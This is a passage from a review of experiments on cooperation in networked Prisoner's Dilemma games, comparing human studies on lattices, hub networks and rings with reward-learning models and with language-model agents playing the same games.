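Clusters may not have room to form in small groups, so Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested 1,229 people at once in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). Most played from schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers placed 625 players on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator got 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. These payoffs correspond to T = 1.43 in Nowak's units, which is within the range where clusters of copying agents on a four-neighbour square lattice keep growing and breaking up.

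In both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent. The two curves were nearly identical, although many simulations of copying agents had predicted that cooperation would be much higher in the network with hubs.

Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, so a hub did not look richer than anyone else. In simulations, hubs help cooperation mainly because agents compare total payoffs, and the experiment did not reproduce that comparison. However, players' next moves did not depend on the payoff differences they saw, so showing totals might not have changed much.

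The number of neighbours had no significant effect on how much a player cooperated. Hubs tend to cooperate in the models with copying and summed payoffs, and almost never cooperate among the Q-learners of Ku and colleagues. Human hubs showed neither pattern, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

### Rings where cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had mostly used payoffs for which theory predicts that cooperation will fail. In their experiments, players were arranged in a ring and linked to the nearest one, two or three players on each side. A player who cooperated lost 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 20, 40 or 60. After each round, players saw their neighbours' moves and total payoffs.

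In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale University played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high and stable when neighbours were fixed, but declined when positions changed every round. In the second half of the game, cooperation was significantly higher with fixed neighbours.

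The second experiment tested the rule b/c > k directly. Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and tried all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours and benefits of two, four or six times the cost. Each combination had four groups of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. After an initial adjustment, cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where b/c was greater than k. It kept falling in the other six, including those where b/c equalled k. Cooperation also declined in three further conditions where b/c was greater than k but neighbours changed every round.

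Cooperators also formed clusters only when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators except where clusters formed. The result held after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, which was higher on average in the combinations of b/c and k where clusters formed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the designs. The critical ratios come from the formula of Taylor and colleagues for small populations. The payoffs used by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues do not form a donation game, so Rand and colleagues converted them with a formula that equals b/c whenever a game is one:

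(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S) = (10 + 7)/(10 − 7) = 5.67

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio used | Critical ratio | Did fixed neighbours help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | no clear effect |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | yes |
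| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | yes |

Low benefits can explain the result of Traulsen and colleagues and several others. Rand and colleagues list four more experiments in which the benefit-to-cost ratio was below the number of neighbours, and one in which the two were equal. The large lattice tested by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is harder to explain because its ratio was well above the threshold. Rand and colleagues point out that each network in that study was run only once, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older players.

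Experimenting breaks up clusters of cooperators, which raises the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) needed for cooperation. Among the online players, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c was greater than k. According to Rand and colleagues, theory predicts that cooperation at this switching rate requires a ratio above 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. The lattice experiment used a ratio of 5.67, not far above the four-neighbour threshold, so somewhat more frequent switching could have prevented cooperation.

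However, people's rate of switching varies with the conditions. Where b/c was at most k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as where b/c was greater than k. Players seem to experiment less when cooperation is going well, whereas in copying models the rate is usually set in advance.

The agreement with b/c > k also does not show that people copy successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues note that a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour gains b and loses kc, so it earns more than under mutual defection exactly when b/c > k. With a benefit of 60, a cost of 10 and two neighbours, it earns 60 − 20 = 40 points. With a benefit of 40, the same cost and six neighbours, it loses 20. A player who keeps cooperating as long as it earns more than zero would follow the same rule without looking at anyone else's payoff.

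Reciprocity leads to the same threshold. If one neighbour always repeats a player's last move and the others ignore it, steady cooperation brings the player an extra b per round and costs kc, so it is worthwhile only when b > kc. Rand and colleagues argue that reciprocity is not the whole explanation, because cooperation declined in many experiments where people met the same neighbours repeatedly. But in most of those experiments, the payoffs would not have made this kind of reciprocity worthwhile either. The experiments therefore support the threshold better than they support the copying model it came from.

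*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists other possible causes of the mismatch between models and experiments, including where the first cooperators happen to be in the network and players learning from others that free-riding is advantageous.

### People as reward learners

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours cooperated. People who defected mostly ignore their neighbours, or even cooperate slightly less when more neighbours cooperate. Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern among the German students. Players with fixed neighbours could easily remember what each neighbour had done, yet they chose their moves in the same way as players who met new people every round.

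If people are a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the network may not affect how much they cooperate. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) describes a model of such a mixture, in which the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found in their experiment that cooperation did not depend on the network.

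In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) simulated agents to find what kind of learning could produce the pattern. An agent cooperates with probability q after defecting and px + r after cooperating, where x is the share of its neighbours that cooperated. Each agent starts with its own p, q and r and revises them during play. Cimini and Sánchez compared several ways of copying neighbours, a rule that computes the best response to the neighbours' last moves, and reinforcement learning based on aspirations.

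With copying, the results depended strongly on the network, and a different rule usually survived in each run. Best responses led to full defection. Reward learners with an aspiration between P and R settled at about 30 per cent cooperation on every network, close to the level in the large experiment. Their values of p, q and r matched those fitted to people's average behaviour. When 20 per cent of the population always defected, overall cooperation fell to 25 per cent, but the learners' values of p, q and r stayed the same.

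The level of cooperation did not depend on how quickly these agents learned, though their values never settled if they learned too quickly. This match therefore does not suggest that a longer payoff memory makes people cooperate more. Because Cimini and Sánchez gave their agents the moody rule from the start, their result explains which version of the rule people use, and why that version does not depend on the network, but not why people use a rule of this form.

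Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, 2016) proposed that reward learning produces both conditional cooperation and moody conditional cooperation. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, 2017) tested this idea with people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups and a repeated public goods game, and concluded that reward learning can account for their behaviour.

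Reward learning might also explain the conflicting results of the network experiments. Ezaki and Masuda's learners also cooperated more on a fixed ring when the benefit was high and neighbours were few, even though they did not copy anyone. The simulations included the Yale experiment's settings of two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost.

### Limits of human memory

Experiments on how much people remember have mostly involved pairs or groups without a network. In 1998, Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either without interruption or with a memory game between rounds. Most uninterrupted players used strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat, which requires remembering only the partner's last move, was more common among those who also played the memory game. Available working memory therefore affects which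 strategy people use, an assumption also made in models of move memory.

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* reports that people cooperate most when their memory is limited, and argues that theories of human cooperation should consider the brain as well as social norms. Horváth and colleagues also found a benefit from limited memory in their network model.

### Choosing and leaving partners

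Experiments with people support the prediction that choosing partners helps cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let players change their links during the game. Cooperation stayed high when players could do so often, because they cut links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators, but it failed when they could do so only rarely. Simulated Q-learners in Weng and Lee's model also cooperated most when they could change their links in every round.

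In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups started at an average of 69.5 per cent cooperation. By the end of 15 rounds, cooperation fell to 42.8 per cent on fixed networks and to 57.0 per cent in groups that received random recommendations about which links to change.

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, placed people on grids with empty sites and let them move short distances. Mobility did not noticeably change the level of cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped cooperating when defectors exploited them. Agents that copy their neighbours can form stable clusters on such grids, partly because they switch only when a neighbour earns more, and being exploited does not by itself make them switch.

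### Language models on a ring

Language models can take the place of the human players. A program describes the game and the last round to a model in words and asks it for a move. The results depend heavily on which model plays, and models change quickly.

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. They ran each setting five times, with groups of 8 or 25 agents. They prompted each model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory and to aim for as many points as possible.

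GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours, and often repeated a two-round cycle. With two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did.

The evidence on b/c > k is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. According to one passage, GPT-4 cooperated at high levels on sparse networks when b/c was greater than k, and much less as the networks became denser. According to another, neither model was more than minimally sensitive to the ratio or the number of neighbours. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every network condition, so clustering did not offset the cost of cooperating, although it did for people.

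Han and colleagues also gave single agents four neighbours that all cooperated at first, then replaced them with defectors in stages over 25 rounds. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude cooperated at high levels at first and almost stopped once three of the four neighbours defected. GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral cooperated about half the time at first and less later. But the paper's discussion describes all the models as drifting towards random play, so this test is also hard to interpret.

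### Language models in the large experiment

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language models on the networks of the 2012 experiment, with the same payoffs. Each agent saw its neighbours' moves and payoffs from the previous round only. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

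Nine openly available models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM, produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the one closest to the human data, llama4:16x17b, for the remaining tests. The table shows the average and standard deviation, across players, of the share of rounds in which each player cooperated.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Model: average | Model: spread |
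|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Network with hubs, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Network with hubs, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Like people, the agents cooperated at similar levels on the two fixed networks, and their cooperation declined early before settling. The agents match people closely on the fixed lattice partly because their model was chosen over eight others that fitted worse there, so the other three rows are better tests.

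People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. This could be a small network effect, or it could reflect the order of play, because the same people played the fixed version first and their cooperation had already declined by the time their neighbours began to change. The language-model agents cooperated more with fixed neighbours on the lattice, but less on the network with hubs.

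The agents were much more alike than people, some of whom nearly always cooperated while others almost never did. If every player cooperated at random 29.1 per cent of the time, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6.4 percentage points in individual cooperation rates over the 51 rounds of the human experiment. The model's spread on the fixed lattice was barely larger, at 6.9 points, so its agents were almost interchangeable.

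The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. Their willingness to cooperate often rose more steeply as more neighbours cooperated, and on the lattice their response after defecting was the opposite of people's. Replacing 20 per cent of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but did not remove the difference. A model can therefore match people's average level of cooperation without responding to neighbours as people do.

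### Other networks of language models

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3 and Phi3 agents played together on three kinds of changing network: small-world, scale-free and random. Llama3 and Mistral cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time on all three, and Phi3 at most 37 per cent. The network mattered more for Gemma3, which cooperated 44 per cent of the time on the small-world network, 53 per cent on the scale-free and 81 per cent on the random. The paper attributes the higher rates on random networks to agents interacting more broadly, but among the reward learners of Son and colleagues, defection was more common when connections were broader.

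*NetworkGames* (2025) gives agents different personalities and places them on regular, small-world and scale-free networks. The paper presents this as the first study of language models in formal network games, although Han and colleagues had published one a year earlier.

### Predictions that still need a test

These experiments tested the effect of fixed neighbours more thoroughly than the effect of memory. Traulsen and colleagues, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, and Rand and colleagues all showed players the results of the latest round, but none varied how many earlier rounds players could see. Their results therefore cannot show whether a longer record of payoffs protects clusters, as it does among the copying agents of Danku and colleagues.

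In the two main experiments with language models, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues showed agents one past round, while Han and colleagues' agents played through a continuing conversation that included earlier rounds. The experiments also used different models, payoffs and networks, so comparing them does not reveal the effect of a longer history.

Ku and colleagues found that Q-learners cooperated most when they had three or four neighbours. The online experiment with two, four and six neighbours cannot locate such a peak because it did not test one or three, and the networks with hubs had too few well-connected players to do so. These experiments also did not separate the people players meet from the people they observe, so they do not test Zhao and colleagues' finding that unequal observation helps cooperators.

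In all the fixed-network experiments with people, players also had to make the same move against every neighbour, so the results do not test Sun and colleagues' prediction that reciprocity can sustain cooperation even in dense networks. Testing it would require letting players choose a separate move for each neighbour, and varying both how many neighbours each player has and how many past rounds each player can see.
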